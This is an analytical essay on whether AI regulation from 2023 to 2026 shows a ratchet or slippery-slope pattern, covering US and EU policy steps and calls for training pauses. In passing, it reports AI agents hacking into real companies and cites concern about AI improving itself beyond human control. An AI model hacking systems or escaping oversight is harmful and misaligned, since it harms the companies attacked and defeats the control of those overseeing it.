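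Higgs's theory is hard to test more generally. His definition, quoted in the Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021), compares the size of government after a crisis with the size it would have reached without the crisis, which nobody can observe. Pandemic rules are easier to test because there would have been none without a pandemic. Denmark ended all of its coronavirus restrictions in September 2021, brought some back that winter, and then dropped them again.

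The spending figures in Higgs's Econlib article also give mixed support for the ratchet. British government spending rose from 12.7% of GDP in 1913 to 26.2% in 1920, after the First World War, which fits the ratchet. But spending in Sweden, which was neutral in both world wars, rose from 31% of GDP in 1960 to 60.1% in 1980, higher than in any other country he lists. Higgs attributes much of the long-run growth to industrialisation, democracy and changing ideas. He also warns that a government's spending is a poor measure of its power to coerce people.

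Of the four restrictions, only surveillance clearly grew. Nobody chose these four at random. If they were a random sample, they would be useful evidence against the view that restrictions nearly always grow, because the chance that exactly one of the four grew would be about 3% if four fifths of all restrictions grew, 25% if half did, and 41% if a fifth did. Adding Volokh's three examples of gun registration makes the count four out of seven, and also adding the expired ban on assault weapons makes it four out of eight. A critic and a proponent can each choose a list that supports them, so the cases show that some restrictions grow and others don't, but not how often restrictions grow.

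### Government AI policy since 2023

The table lists the main steps in American and European policy. "Wider" means a government restricted more activities or gained more power to enforce existing rules.

| Date | Step | Status | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden requires developers to report very large training runs | Executive order | Wider |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Law | Wider |
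| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Failed bill | No change |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Executive order | Narrower |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department drops a planned worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Withdrawn rule | Narrower |
| September 2025 | California adopts SB 53 | Law | Wider |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Law, effective January 2027 | Wider |
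| June 2026 | The Trump administration suspends Anthropic's Claude Fable | Executive action | Wider while it lasted |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones duties on high-risk systems and adds bans on some AI-generated sexual images | Law | Narrower and wider |
| August 2026 | The European Commission gains power to fine developers of general-purpose models | Law | Wider |
| September 2026 | Six technology companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary | No change in law |
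| November 2026 | The United States requires licences for chips sent to data centres that serve barred countries | Regulation | Wider |
| By late 2026 | Illinois adopts a law on audits | Law | Wider |

More of these steps widened restrictions than narrowed them, but there was hardly any law on frontier AI in 2023, so there was little to narrow. Most of the widening steps are also among the milder disputed measures, such as disclosure, audits and duties to assess risk. Neither the United States nor the EU has enacted a compute cap or a halt. Nautilus reported in the autumn of 2026 that the American and Chinese governments had refused to slow AI through regulation.

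The clearest reversal is Trump's revocation of the 2023 executive order, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. But the government's AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and California later used the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Policy therefore doesn't seem to have returned fully to where it was before the order, although an institute that tests models restricts very little by itself.

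California's record fits the idea of small steps better. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because a rule based on size could miss dangerous smaller models. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York followed with a similar law. Illinois then passed an audit law, reviving a requirement from SB 1047.

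But these laws passed despite opposition. Companies lobbied over all the major bills, and New York's became weaker before it was final. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million in the version the legislature passed in June 2025 to $1 million in the final version. Opponents also tried to block state AI laws altogether. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

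European policy loosened and tightened at the same time. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its rules on high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. A week after that change took effect, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Legislators had set that date in the original Act, so the new power doesn't show that a first restriction led to a second. The new bans on sexual images respond to harm that people had already suffered, so they aren't based on the lead-time argument.

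The White House accord calls for companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but no court can enforce it. A critic might see it as preparation for a binding rule, since it would give companies and officials practice in arranging audits. Volokh describes such learning as one way a first step makes the next one easier. A proponent might instead fear that companies will cite the accord as a reason to have no law at all. So far, no binding rule has followed from the accord, and companies have not used it to argue against one.

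Proposals have grown much faster than law. The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a hostile opinion piece, describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would outlaw building more AI computing capacity in the United States, along with related exports. The bill goes well beyond anything Congress has enacted. Its supporters also want to protect jobs, so even people who think AI can't cause human extinction could vote for it. Sanders also told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development, and threatened action in the Senate if they didn't.

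Some AI companies now ask for more restrictions too. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026) reports. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to train its successor, in case AI starts improving itself beyond human control. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January.

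This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that demands would escalate as AI became more capable. But the prediction doesn't separate the effect of earlier restrictions from that of better models. Between 2023 and 2026, AI agents hacked into real companies, models began to find serious security flaws without help, and voters became more worried. The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections have also made safety legislation more likely. Any of these could have led to the 2026 proposals even without earlier laws.

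One could tell the explanations apart by comparing places that adopted early restrictions with similar places that didn't, and seeing where demands for stronger ones grew faster. The American states don't allow a fair comparison yet. New York modelled its law on California's, so the two are hardly separate cases, and the states that legislated first may have been the most worried to begin with.

### Hendrycks's case for a blunter measure

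Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has clearly expanded his demands. The center's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. At the DealBook Summit in November 2026, Constantin reports, he proposed an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He said that he used to favour narrow technical rules but that the companies had blocked them for years. "So now it's, we're going to need a more blunt intervention," he said.

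Critics can fairly cite this as an example of escalation. Hendrycks went from supporting safety plans and audits to supporting a pause with no end date, and he didn't name an exit condition in the remarks that Constantin reports. But he would limit the pause's scope by exempting narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and voice models. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and would spend the pause making them more secure and helping to patch critical infrastructure.

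Hendrycks says, however, that he wants the second restriction because the first didn't pass. This differs from a slippery slope as Volokh describes it, in which passing a first restriction makes a second more likely. If Hendrycks is right, companies that opposed narrow rules for fear of broader ones helped create the demand for broader ones.

The record only partly supports Hendrycks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it. But California, New York and Illinois then passed narrower laws, so the companies didn't block everything. Hendrycks also gave a political reason for speaking up. He said the midterms had shown how strongly voters feel about AI and had made it easier for politicians to discuss a pause. Someone who had always wanted a pause might have chosen the same moment to call for one.

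Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, and a year later Amodei went further, asking for a government power to halt development. He explained that "everything is happening faster" and that AI was surpassing people in one field after another. If advocates ask for more both when narrow rules fail and when they pass, the failure of those rules probably isn't the main cause. More capable models and the incidents of 2026 could explain both men's positions.

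Hendrycks's explanation would be more convincing if advocates who won strong audit or licensing laws then stopped asking for more. It is too early to check, since New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. Anyone checking would also need to know what these advocates privately wanted at the start, because someone who asks for an audit as a first step towards a halt will keep asking for more whether or not the audit works.

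Volokh suggests that people who oppose gun confiscation can accept registration more easily if a constitution protects some right to own guns, because the courts would stop a total ban. Firm legal protection for home computers and unrestricted academic research might likewise persuade some critics of AI restrictions to accept audits or a register of large data centres. An ordinary statute would give weaker protection, since the next Congress could repeal it. Some proponents of restrictions would also refuse to rule out stronger measures in advance, because they believe cheaper training may one day make them necessary.
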